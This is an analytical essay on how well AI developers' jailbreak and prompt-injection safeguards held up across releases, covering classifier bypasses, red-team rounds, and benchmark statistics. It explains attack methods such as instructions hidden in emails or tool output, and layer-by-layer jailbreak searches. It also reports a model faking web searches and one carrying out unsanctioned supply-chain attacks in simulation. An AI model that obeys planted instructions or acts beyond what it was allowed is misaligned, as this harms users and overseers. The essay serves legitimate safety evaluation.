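The reduction in running cost is the best-supported result. Wang and colleagues argue that a filter should be judged together on security, running cost and the trouble it causes ordinary users. Anthropic's classifiers clearly improved on the last two. The fourth version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* costs about a twenty-ninth as much to run as the first and refuses slightly less traffic. Its refusal rate of 0.05% of all traffic is also far below the 0.38-point increase in refusals reported in the 2025 paper, but that comparison is looser because the increase was measured on a small sample. The chemical-weapons version also covered fewer subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the wider list of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

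The gain in security is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues report that successes fell from 0.0187 per thousand queries for separate checks to 0.005 for the final version, a nearly fourfold improvement, but the second rate comes from a single success in 198,000 queries. If successes arrive at a constant rate per query, that result is consistent with any true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rate for separate checks. If the two versions were equally strong and had 14 successes between them, the final version would have had one or none about 15% of the time.

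The three later versions all read the question and answer together, so their results can be pooled. They had 8 successful attacks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for separate checks. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to joint checking about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that joint checking made the classifiers harder to beat, and it agrees with what Anthropic had learned about how attackers got past separate checks. The data are not enough to rank the three later versions against each other. The 4.5% figure is also probably too low, because the calculation treats attacks as independent, and one tester with a good idea may submit several related ones.

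The final version had the longest minimum time to a first success, 30 hours, but the paper's time measure is weaker evidence than it appears. The minimum over one success will usually be longer than the minimum over 13, just as the fastest of 13 runners will usually beat a runner picked at random.

Other test conditions also changed, some in ways likely to increase the number of successful attacks and others in ways likely to reduce it. From the two-stage version on, Anthropic gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It also raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The table still counts an attack that answers six of eight questions as a success, so the new payments discouraged some of the attacks being counted. The protected model changed too. Cunningham and colleagues doubt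 that this mattered much, because the earlier paper had found that the classifiers provide most of the protection. The comparison on the bounty prompts supports their view.

The choice of testers may matter more than any of this. The two-stage version also had a clean record against the bounty testers, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks that those testers had missed. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert result for the final version, so its clean record against the bounty testers does not show that experts would fail to break it.

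### Attacks that the testers did not try

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology questions past classifiers that Anthropic had deployed on three Claude models.

Nobody could have predicted this from the thousands of hours of human testing. By a standard rule of thumb, no successes in 4,720 hours means a true success rate below about one per 1,600 hours, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to similar people using similar methods, not to a method that none of them tried.

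Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbeatable. The company can add a newly discovered attack to the training data and retrain the classifiers. Attackers then have to spend time and money searching for another, and Anthropic may notice them if they keep setting off the classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and relying on monitoring to catch the rest. Anthropic expects that testers will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

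This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that one successful attack makes the classifiers worthless, but it depends on Anthropic hearing about an attack before it does damage. Testers report what they find because Anthropic pays them to, while a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would keep quiet. If safety depends on detection and repair, we also need to know how long Anthropic takes to notice an attack and fix the weakness, and none of the bounty rounds measured either.

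### Fable 5: a bypass, a suspension and a patch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners can use. Anthropic's system card for the two models concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying model, much depends on its classifiers. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

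Anthropic reported at launch that an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first look. It also reported that an outside partner had seen Fable 5 refuse every harmful single-message cyber request, even under common public attacks. A universal jailbreak now meant anything that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, a higher bar than the earlier six questions out of eight.

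Three days later Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, because the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals and it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic is the only source for the reason, since the order gave no details. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

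Anthropic considers the bypass minor. Every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. No one had found a universal jailbreak during the bounty for the model that prompted the order, but a narrow bypass alarmed the government. That bypass was close to the kind of result Willison had wanted Anthropic to count.

The repair took about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted its order on 30 June. That is fast, and it supports the argument that known attacks can be patched. But the 99% figure measures resistance to only one attack, which the company had just trained the classifier to block. The new classifier also flags more of users' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

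Fable 5 is hard to add to the earlier series because its classifiers were so cautious. Up to 5% of its sessions involved a switch to the weaker model, while the final version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of traffic. The first figure is for sessions and the second is for single exchanges, and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some of Fable 5's extra security came from blocking more. At first, its classifiers blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution, retrained the classifier and cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but published no new count of red-teaming hours alongside the change.

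Anthropic changed both its measure of success and its list of forbidden uses again for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, whereas earlier documents reported on universal jailbreaks. If "critical" refers to the top class in the severity scale Anthropic proposed in June, a jailbreak must now be very severe to count, since Anthropic's example of that class is one already being used to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, which it attributes partly to allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction comes from a change in policy, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier distinguishes defenders from attackers.

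## OpenAI's published scores from release to release

Anthropic changed its testers, rewards and protected models from one round to the next. OpenAI's system cards avoid part of that problem because OpenAI runs several releases through the same test and reports the scores side by side. The GPT-5.6 card gives scores on several safety tests for releases as far back as GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a few of the same tests and adds scores for Astra, the flagship released in September. Some scores rise sharply, many barely change, and a few fall.

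### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

OpenAI's scores have risen most steeply for resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The model should treat that instruction as text to summarise and not follow it.

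OpenAI tests this by planting known attacks in the output of the model's tools. One test covers connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox. Another uses stronger attacks on web search and function-calling, in which the model runs other software. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
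| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

On search and function-calling, failures fell from about 58% to 9%. Without a GPT-5.5 score, we can't tell which of the last two releases brought most of the final improvement. The connectors test was nearly saturated by GPT-5.4, meaning that a better model could score hardly any higher.

In September OpenAI retired both tests as saturated, although Sol had still failed 9% of the harder one. It replaced them with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through repeated play against defending models. Resistance to GPT-Red's hidden instructions rose from 96.23%, apparently Sol's score, to 99.79% for Astra. Failures therefore fell 18-fold, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra had been trained against the same attacker that tested it.

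The gain was smaller in an outside test. Gray Swan AI ran 1,810 attacks from its own attack arenas and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. OpenAI reports rates of 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold drop in two months.

Prompt injection mostly endangers the user, though. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can ask for it directly, so these scores are weak evidence about the kind of misuse that AISI and Anthropic tested for.

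### Refusals with the other safeguards switched off

OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation is closer to that kind of misuse. OpenAI turns off the classifiers and other production safeguards, then attacks the model with strategies from its own red-teaming exercises. The attacks run over several turns and adapt to the model's replies.

The scoring is harsh because, with a budget of *n* attacks, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving harmful help in all *n*. A model that resisted each attack 95% of the time would withstand all of ten independent attacks about 60% of the time. If the grader mistakes even one harmless reply for a harmful one, the model also fails, so the scores get noisier as the budget grows.

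Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI presents the results in a chart and calls them "directional rather than definitive". The refusal training apparently didn't get much harder to break, but the results cover only that layer, so Sol's complete set of safeguards could still be stronger than GPT-5.5's.

Scores on most of the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real ones, also changed little. From GPT-5.1 to Sol, the share of acceptable answers fell from 0.955 to 0.934 for violent wrongdoing and from 0.990 to 0.987 for non-violent wrongdoing. It rose from 0.808 to 0.982 for hate and fell from 0.800 to 0.708 for gore, which OpenAI singles out as the exception to otherwise similar performance.

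Even the drop in gore may be noise. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each category has, but all seven models' gore scores match a whole number of acceptable answers out of 65. If the set does have 65 prompts, Sol gave acceptable answers to 46 and GPT-5.1 to 52. Two equally good models would differ by that much fairly often by chance.

Scores for refusing prohibited cyber requests improved from GPT-5.5 to Sol, rising from 0.928 to 0.981 on prompts from real traffic and from 0.975 to 0.998 on synthetic prompts. OpenAI lists no over-refusal rate with these scores, so Sol may be better at recognising attacks or just more likely to decline anything about hacking. For biology, OpenAI publishes both refusal scores and over-refusal rates.

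### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

The benign column in the table below matters because a model that refused to discuss biology at all would get a perfect score on the severe prompts. Dual-use prompts are requests whose answers could be used for either medicine or a weapon.

| Model | Severe prompts, safe | Dual-use prompts, safe | Benign prompts, not over-refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
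| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 | 4.9 |

The Astra row comes from a separate card. GPT-5.5's scores on all three kinds of prompt are the same in both cards, and so are Sol's. This suggests that OpenAI kept the test the same, though it may have just copied the old scores across.

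In the severe column, unsafe answers rose from 3.9% with GPT-5.4 to 5.7% with Sol, two releases later, and did not fall until Astra. OpenAI acknowledges "a slight safety regression" from GPT-5.5 to Sol. But that column leaves out over-refusals, which fell from 30% of benign prompts with GPT-5.4 to 1% with Sol. GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 partly because it refused so much, with twice GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate of 15%.

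The separation column is a way to tell whether a model has got better at distinguishing requests or has only become stricter. It is not OpenAI's measure. It comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of picking out signals from noise. Suppose that a model gives each request a suspicion score and declines those above a threshold, and that the scores of severe and benign requests form two bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold makes the model decline more requests of both kinds. To decline more severe requests without also declining more benign ones, the model needs a wider gap between the curves. In standard deviations, that gap is

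d′ = z(S) + z(B)

Here S is the share of severe prompts handled safely, B is the share of benign prompts handled without over-refusing, and z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve. For Sol, z(0.943) is 1.58 and z(0.989) is 2.29, so the sum is about 3.9.

On this measure, GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5.2 at telling requests apart and only had a lower threshold. Each later release widened the gap, including the two that scored slightly worse on severe prompts. A single threshold simplifies real refusals, since a model can also give a partial answer, and OpenAI doesn't publish the sample sizes needed to calculate the gap's margin of error. A difference as small as that between 0.958 and 0.943 could be chance unless OpenAI scored around 1,600 separate prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models got the same prompts.

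Results from an outside test are less encouraging about the last step, from Sol to Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards running. They refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but they also allowed fewer benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. The same formula gives a separation of 2.7 for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, so a stricter threshold could explain the whole increase in correct refusals.

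The two tests measure slightly different things. OpenAI scored the model alone against OpenAI's own policy, while SecureBio may want refusals for some requests that OpenAI deliberately allows. OpenAI also draws its training examples and test prompts from similar sources, which could make Astra look better on OpenAI's test than on anyone else's. SecureBio's result deserves at least as much weight as OpenAI's in judging whether Astra's safeguards distinguish requests better than Sol's.

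OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims a "Pareto improvement" for Astra, meaning it handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. The claim covers a broad mix of topics, but it narrowly fails in biology, where Astra refused 2.2% of benign prompts and Sol refused 1.1%.

A stricter threshold can still be the right choice, depending on how common each kind of request is and how bad each mistake is. Suppose OpenAI's models get 1,000 benign questions about advanced biology for every severe one. At the rates in the table, replacing GPT-5.4 with Sol would mean about 16,000 more useful answers for each additional unsafe one. That trade looks very good if the unsafe answer is one step of many and a classifier might stop it anyway, but worse if a determined attacker can keep rephrasing until they get an unsafe answer.

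OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal threshold that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky, so it no longer has to pick one threshold for everyone.

### The "ten times" claim

OpenAI also claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. It doesn't give the number of blocks, the period covered or its definition of "potentially harmful". The safeguards could be catching ten times as many attackers, or OpenAI could now be blocking many things it used to allow.

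The second reading fits OpenAI's other figures better. GPT-5.6's monitors caught 80.6% of the cyber examples in OpenAI's difficult test set, and OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's. If the GPT-5.5 system as a whole also caught about 80%, even a perfect successor could catch only 1.25 times as much of the same activity. Better detection alone could explain a tenfold increase on such examples only if the older system had caught about 8% of them. The new detectors that read Sol's internal activity may have improved detection, but probably not tenfold.

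A stricter threshold could produce the figure. Suppose, for example, that one exchange in 10,000 is malicious, and that the old system blocks 80% of malicious exchanges along with one harmless exchange in every 10,000, for a total of 1.8 blocks per 10,000 exchanges. If a new system makes 18 blocks per 10,000, at most one can be of a malicious exchange, so at least 17 are of harmless exchanges. Blocks have risen tenfold, but the share of malicious exchanges blocked can rise only from 80% to 100%.

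OpenAI is fairly open about having become stricter. It calls the approach "more conservative" and warns of friction for benign users. It lets people retry blocked requests on a less capable model, and it restricts some dual-use work, such as large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities, to users it has vetted.

The Astra card shows how much legitimate work this can stop. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Sol completed 5% of the tasks under the standard safeguards and 90% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for verified defenders. The corresponding figures for Astra were 2.4% and 92%.

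A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because a defender and an attacker can type the same request. OpenAI has to either find out who is asking or refuse both. Refusing both stops attackers, so the tenfold increase may well have made Sol safer. But the increase is a policy choice that OpenAI can reverse, and the company plans to reduce the effect on benign users.

### Why the cards don't form one long series

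OpenAI warns against joining the scores in its system cards into a single curve covering several years, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

Sol's scores show how badly the joined curve could mislead. On severe biology prompts, Sol was safe 94.3% of the time in the refusal test but only 10.3% of the time in the Astra card's fixed set of jailbreaks. The jailbreak prompts are much harder because OpenAI had automated attackers write them specifically to beat earlier GPT models.

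A test built this way also exaggerates progress. If an old and a new model are equally strong and each fails on its own random 5% of prompts, a test made up only of the old model's failures will give the old model a score of 0% and the new one about 95%. Astra scored 98.2% on the severe biology jailbreaks, and some of its lead over Sol must come from this selection.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in the multi-turn jailbreak evaluation, where the attackers were quite different from those in its training.

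The Production Benchmarks have a similar history. OpenAI introduced them when its older "Standard" tests had become relatively saturated, and built them around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If scores from the two sets of tests were plotted as one curve, they would drop at the switch to the Production Benchmarks even if no model had changed.

Smaller changes also make scores harder to compare across releases. OpenAI merged harassment into the hate category for the GPT-5.6 card. For Astra, it began judging a model's actions as well as its replies. The scores for older models in each card also come from their latest versions, so if OpenAI has improved GPT-5.5 since its launch, comparing it with Sol understates the company's progress since then.

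### Replaying real conversations with the new model

All these tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so they can't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. To estimate this, OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the replies that break OpenAI's rules.

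OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with Sol and forecast about the same overall rate of violations as for GPT-5.5. It forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. To limit the effect of flaws in the simulation, OpenAI compared Sol's results with a replay of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's actual record.

OpenAI then applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as extreme as the observed one would be if both models had the same true rate. It flagged differences for which this probability was below 10%. In the two flagged categories, prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and prohibited mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

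That 10% threshold is lenient, and OpenAI didn't adjust it for testing many categories at once. With nine or ten categories, about one would show a statistically significant change by chance even if nothing had changed. But the test can also miss large changes in rare categories. If OpenAI had replayed 100,000 conversations, a rise from 9 harassment violations to 17 would not have been significant, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. "About the same" therefore means that OpenAI found no broad change, but some rare violations could have become twice as common.

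OpenAI estimated the simulation's error by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might come out as 12 or about 8. This test doesn't show how accurate the forecast is, because a new model can also change what people ask. OpenAI had also published a forecast for GPT-5.5, but it later changed its methods too much to check that forecast fairly.

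Earlier forecasts have a better-documented record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared predictions for several GPT-5 models with what happened after release. Among violations whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts, the kind of test behind the Production Benchmarks, did so in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance. A small rise or fall in those benchmarks is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary users will see.

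Williams and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for a model using its browser as a calculator and passing this off as a web search, a behavior that has little to do with misuse.

For severe misuse, rarity is the bigger problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Sol's forecast also leaves out businesses that reach the model through their own software. And because it replays messages that people wrote to GPT-5.5, it doesn't include the different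 messages that attackers will write as they adapt to Sol's refusals.

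## Finding, fixing and retesting: the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has testers attack its safeguards before a release to learn what real attackers will write as they adapt, and then fixes the weaknesses the testers find. Its cyber safeguards went through this process several times in 2026, with AISI as one of the testers.

The cycle starts when a tester reports a jailbreak. OpenAI asks testers for a record of each attack so that its staff can reproduce it, and the staff then assess how serious it is. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether each jailbreak produced prohibited output on several different requests, then tried the ones that did on long hacking benchmarks. Next, OpenAI changes the safeguards, for instance by retraining a classifier or rewriting the policy that the safety reasoner applies. Someone then runs the attack again, ideally the tester who found it,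 because that tester knows which small changes might make it work again.

OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against new models, a practice engineers call regression testing. Old weaknesses can return because some fixes don't carry over to new models. For example, OpenAI has to train separate detectors for each model to read its internal activity.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because, it argues, an attacker's effort would rise exponentially if each of the dozens to hundreds of exchanges in a serious cyberattack needed its own jailbreak. This argument is strong if blocked attackers also lose their account or their progress, but much weaker if they can just rephrase the request. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and half of all attempts at any step succeed. An attacker who can retry a blocked step needs about 40 attempts on average, while one who has to start again from the first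 step after every block needs about two million.

### GPT-5.5: a repair that AISI couldn't check

AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks where the model uses software tools. OpenAI doesn't state how many requests it supplied, but even if there were only ten, success on all of them would imply a success rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

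OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration fault. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI gave the same account. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April without that verification.

The fault is not evidence that the repair failed. OpenAI also had outside red teams attack GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and it reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. But this claim covers only those campaigns, so outsiders have to trust that the repair for AISI's jailbreak worked.

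The fault shows why retesting has to cover the exact system the public will use. A company can write a good fix and then leave it switched off in one product, or send testers a version with different settings from the public one.

### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attacking and repairing GPT-5.6's safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch in July. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The jailbroken model appeared to do as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks, unlike Claude Opus 4, whose science scores dropped sharply under attack.

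OpenAI does not give a time for each round, only that AISI "often" developed the jailbreaks "within hours". By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The four private red teams started on 3 June, about five weeks before launch, and OpenAI states that it mitigated all their findings in time. It doesn't make such a clear claim about AISI's jailbreaks. Some of them may still have worked at launch, or OpenAI may just have worded the two passages differently.

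AISI would probably have needed much longer than a few hours without its grey-box access, because an ordinary attacker sees only a refusal or a blocked reply and has to guess the reason. In AISI's 2025 tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI went further by switching off some protections so that AISI could attack the others separately.

A simplified example shows how much time this kind of access can save. Suppose one attack idea in 100 gets past the model's refusals and, independently, one in 100 gets past the classifiers. An attacker who sees only the final result needs about 10,000 ideas to find one that gets past both. Someone who can test each layer separately needs about 100 for each, or 200 in total, if the two successful ideas can be combined. At that ratio, six hours of testing would correspond to 300 hours for an outsider. Real attack ideas don't combine so neatly, so the actual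 saving could be much smaller.

### From 10% to 0%

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the 700,000 GPU hours. Its methods included training an attacking model with reinforcement learning and refining attacks against the system during the search. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks.

With blocking switched off, the jailbroken Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. It solved 10.0% with the original safeguards running and none after OpenAI repaired them.

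The original safeguards therefore already stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbroken model could otherwise have solved. They may have done this without reliably recognising individual harmful steps. OpenAI describes attacks that have to get past the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls (occasions when the model runs other software). Suppose a task takes 200 calls, one block ends it, and each call has the same independent chance of being blocked. Blocking 1% of calls would then cut the success rate from 83% to about 11%, and blocking 3.5% would cut it to less than 0.1%.

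On these assumptions, a fairly small improvement in detection is enough to turn 10% into 0%, but a single harmful request would still get through more than 96% of the time. (The real detection rate per call is probably higher, because the calls in one task probably resemble each other, so the classifiers tend to catch or miss them together.) This supports OpenAI's view that long attacks are easier to stop than short ones. It also means that the 0% applies only to long hacking tasks, not to a request for one paragraph of advice.

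The larger limitation is that OpenAI tested the fix with the same attack it was designed to stop. A classifier can learn to recognise that attack and still miss one based on a different idea. Anthropic's 99% block rate for the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension has the same limitation. To measure protection against new attacks, OpenAI would need jailbreaks from someone whose earlier findings were not used in the fix.

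AISI's testing comes close to this. It kept finding universal jailbreaks in a system that OpenAI also searched automatically, using 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI doesn't give the order of the two campaigns, so AISI may have found some of its jailbreaks before the automated search led to repairs. But AISI succeeded in every round and expected to find more, which suggests that many vulnerabilities remained after the repairs.

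### How many flaws are left?

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of jailbreaks it fixed in GPT-5.6, and if it did, we could infer very little from it about how many flaws remain.

One hypothetical system has 25 flaws that are easy to find, and another has 2,000 that are hard to find. A red team spends a month on each system and finds 20 flaws in each, and the developer fixes them all.

| | 25 flaws | 2,000 flaws |
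|---|---|---|
| Chance that a team finds a given flaw in a month | 80% | 1% |
| Flaws found and repaired | 20 | 20 |
| Flaws left | 5 | 1,980 |
| New flaws that an equally good team would find next month | 4 | about 20 |
| Increase in average time to the next discovery | fivefold | 1% |
| Flaws that two separate teams would both find in the original system | 16 | 0.2 on average |

The developer could report for both systems that testers found 20 flaws and that it fixed them all, even though the fixes removed 80% of the flaws in one system and 1% in the other.

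AISI's success in every round doesn't show which of the two systems GPT-5.6 resembles. If five flaws were left, each with an 80% chance of being found, an equally good team would still find at least one about 99.97% of the time, so a tester who reports only whether they broke the system would almost certainly report "yes" for both.

Times and counts for each round would be much more informative. If AISI had needed five hours in one round and 25 in the next, that would suggest the repairs were leaving fewer flaws to find. If it had needed five hours every time, they probably weren't. "Often within hours" fits the second pattern only slightly better. AISI also learned more about the system with each round, which would have made its later searches faster and could have hidden some of the improvement.

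The overlap between teams gives another way to tell. Ecologists use the same idea to count the fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same. If the second team's finds are a fair sample, the share that the first team had also found should be close to the share of all *N* flaws that the first team found:

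*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If two teams each find 20 flaws and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 25. If none are the same, the formula gives no estimate, but a total below about 150 would be unlikely, because two random sets of 20 from a total that small would overlap at least 95% of the time.

OpenAI's current process makes this hard to measure because it repaired GPT-5.6 while the private teams were still testing. If OpenAI fixes a flaw that one team reported before another team finds it, the overlap between the teams' findings shrinks, which would make the number of flaws look too large. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping an unrepaired copy for all the teams to attack.

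Teams that think alike cause the opposite error. Suppose a system has 20 obvious flaws and 2,000 obscure ones. If two teams each found only the 20 obvious flaws, they would conclude that there were no others. This is a concern with OpenAI's testers, because many have worked with the company for several launches and all get similar information about its safeguards.

The most useful comparison would therefore be between very different attackers. OpenAI presumably has the data to check how many of AISI's jailbreaks its automated search had already found, and could publish the number. If the search had found most of them, few jailbreaks would probably remain to be found, at least of the kinds both methods can find. If it had found none, its 700,000 GPU hours would have covered only a small part of the attacks a skilled person can think of.

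Someone would also have to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. A hundred differently worded prompts may exploit one weakness, and one good repair may stop all of them. If each repair in the 2,000-flaw system closed 100 related flaws, 20 repairs could be enough to fix them all. A tester can check how broadly a repair works by varying the original attack and counting the variants that still succeed.

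### Six hours after seven

The six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards is one hour less than AISI had earlier needed for Model B's biological safeguards, but this difference isn't evidence that safeguards got weaker or stronger.

The most obvious difference is the subject. In AISI's earlier test of a single model, changing only the subject made a thirtyfold difference. Cyber safeguards are also harder to build because so much hacking work is legitimate. Six hours might be a big improvement over earlier cyber safeguards, but AISI has published no earlier cyber time to compare it with.

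The attacks also had to meet different standards. The one on GPT-5.5 worked on all the requests supplied and in long tasks with tools, while the one on Model B succeeded 89% of the time. A more reliable attack usually takes longer to find. But AISI's attackers have probably become more skilled, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they used their automated technique on GPT-5.5.

Even if all of this had been the same, one recorded time per system would be far too little data to compare them. If an expert has a constant chance of success per minute, as assumed earlier, the average time for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 1/45 of Model B's to 33 times as long.

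GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are a better pair to compare. OpenAI developed both models and published their system cards eleven weeks apart, and AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of both. Between the two cards, OpenAI added the detectors that read the model's internal activity and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), "significantly improved the robustness" of its system-level safeguards. Another 40-fold increase would have raised the time AISI needed from six hours to 240, or six working weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, which often took hours. A doubling or tripling would easily fit those times, as would no improvement.

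### Astra and the autumn tests

OpenAI's next release, Astra, gives some evidence that the repairs lasted. When OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced a qualifying exploit. The result for the variations is more encouraging because it suggests that OpenAI had fixed more than the exact attacks that testers sent in.

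OpenAI's search for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations for these too. Its searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so outsiders would probably have needed longer to find these jailbreaks.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Their testing of GPT-5.6 had produced findings for OpenAI to fix, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the criteria changed. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak counted as universal if it drew prohibited output on multiple examples. For Astra, OpenAI looked for jailbreaks that enabled forbidden behaviour while preserving the model's ability to do the work, so some of the GPT-5.6 findings might not have qualified. OpenAI also showed GPT-5.6's outside testers the safety reasoner's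 reasoning, but doesn't mention doing so for Astra.

The overlap method can't be used here because the outside teams had no qualifying finds to compare with OpenAI's own. Their result is consistent with the system having a few well-hidden flaws or thousands.

OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on Astra, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.6, but it may not have searched less. The Astra figure covers one measured part of the work and counts only the computing used by the model under attack. OpenAI also says that newer attackers such as GPT-Red find more with the same computing.

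An AISI test of Astra's safeguards against misuse would be the natural next comparison, but AISI had not announced one in the posts it listed by late October. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That test covers what the model does without being asked, so it doesn't measure how hard it is for a malicious user to bypass the safeguards.

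AISI's other safeguard test that autumn covered open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. The safeguard was to leave dangerous material out of the models' training data. On 26 October, AISI reported that this was effective and selective but might not survive further training by a user. If it doesn't, the developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

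## A public attack competition: do more capable models resist better?

AISI bases its view that safeguards depend more on a developer's effort than on a model's capability partly on a public competition. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan AI let anyone attack 22 AI models from eight developers, with the models' names hidden. AISI was the main sponsor and shared the judging with its US counterpart. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes. The successes in Gray Swan's published results table (2025) add up to 62,137.

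### Agents with rules to break

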